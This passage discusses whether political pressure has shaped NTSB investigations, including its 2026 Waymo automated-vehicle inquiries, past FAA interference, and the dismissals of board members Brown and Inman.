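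The Senate's 1974 report documents interference with the board, including the FAA's attempt to rewrite accident reports and the removal of the executive director. But the board rejected the FAA's request, and the committee did not identify any accident finding that political pressure had changed.

Brown and Inman were dismissed in 2025 and 2026, but the reasons are in dispute. Brown alleged racial discrimination, and the White House accused Inman of misconduct. Neither explanation involves an attempt to change a report. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Panel Examines Railroad Regulation, Safety Investigation Panel Nominees* reports that Democrats raised concerns about political influence at a Senate hearing on new nominees, but these concerns are not evidence that such influence has occurred.

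No public evidence shows that anyone in government changed, delayed or stopped an NTSB inquiry into an automated vehicle. The board opened both of its 2026 Waymo investigations after Brown's dismissal. It published the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus three days before Inman's dismissal, and later added another incident to that investigation.

Nobody appears to have retaliated against the NTSB over its treatment of Elon Musk's company Tesla either, although there was an obvious opportunity. The board had removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018 and criticised it severely two years later. In early 2025 Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was cutting staff at many agencies, including the Department of Transportation, but Homendy reported no cuts at the NTSB.

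This evidence is reassuring but limited, because pressure can stay hidden for years. The chairman who received the FAA's 1970 request had promised to report such attempts but did not, and the public learned the details only because a Senate committee investigated. A member who fears dismissal and so decides not to propose a recommendation may leave no record.

In 2019, NTSB member Homendy publicly accused NHTSA of putting technology before saving lives in its approach to automated vehicles. The law then protected her from dismissal for saying so, but today the President could immediately dismiss a member who made the same accusation.

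When the board finishes the Waymo investigations, outsiders will be better able to look for signs of pressure by comparing its published evidence with its conclusions. If the evidence showed a weakness in federal oversight that the recommendations did not mention, members would have to explain why, though they might have a good technical reason.
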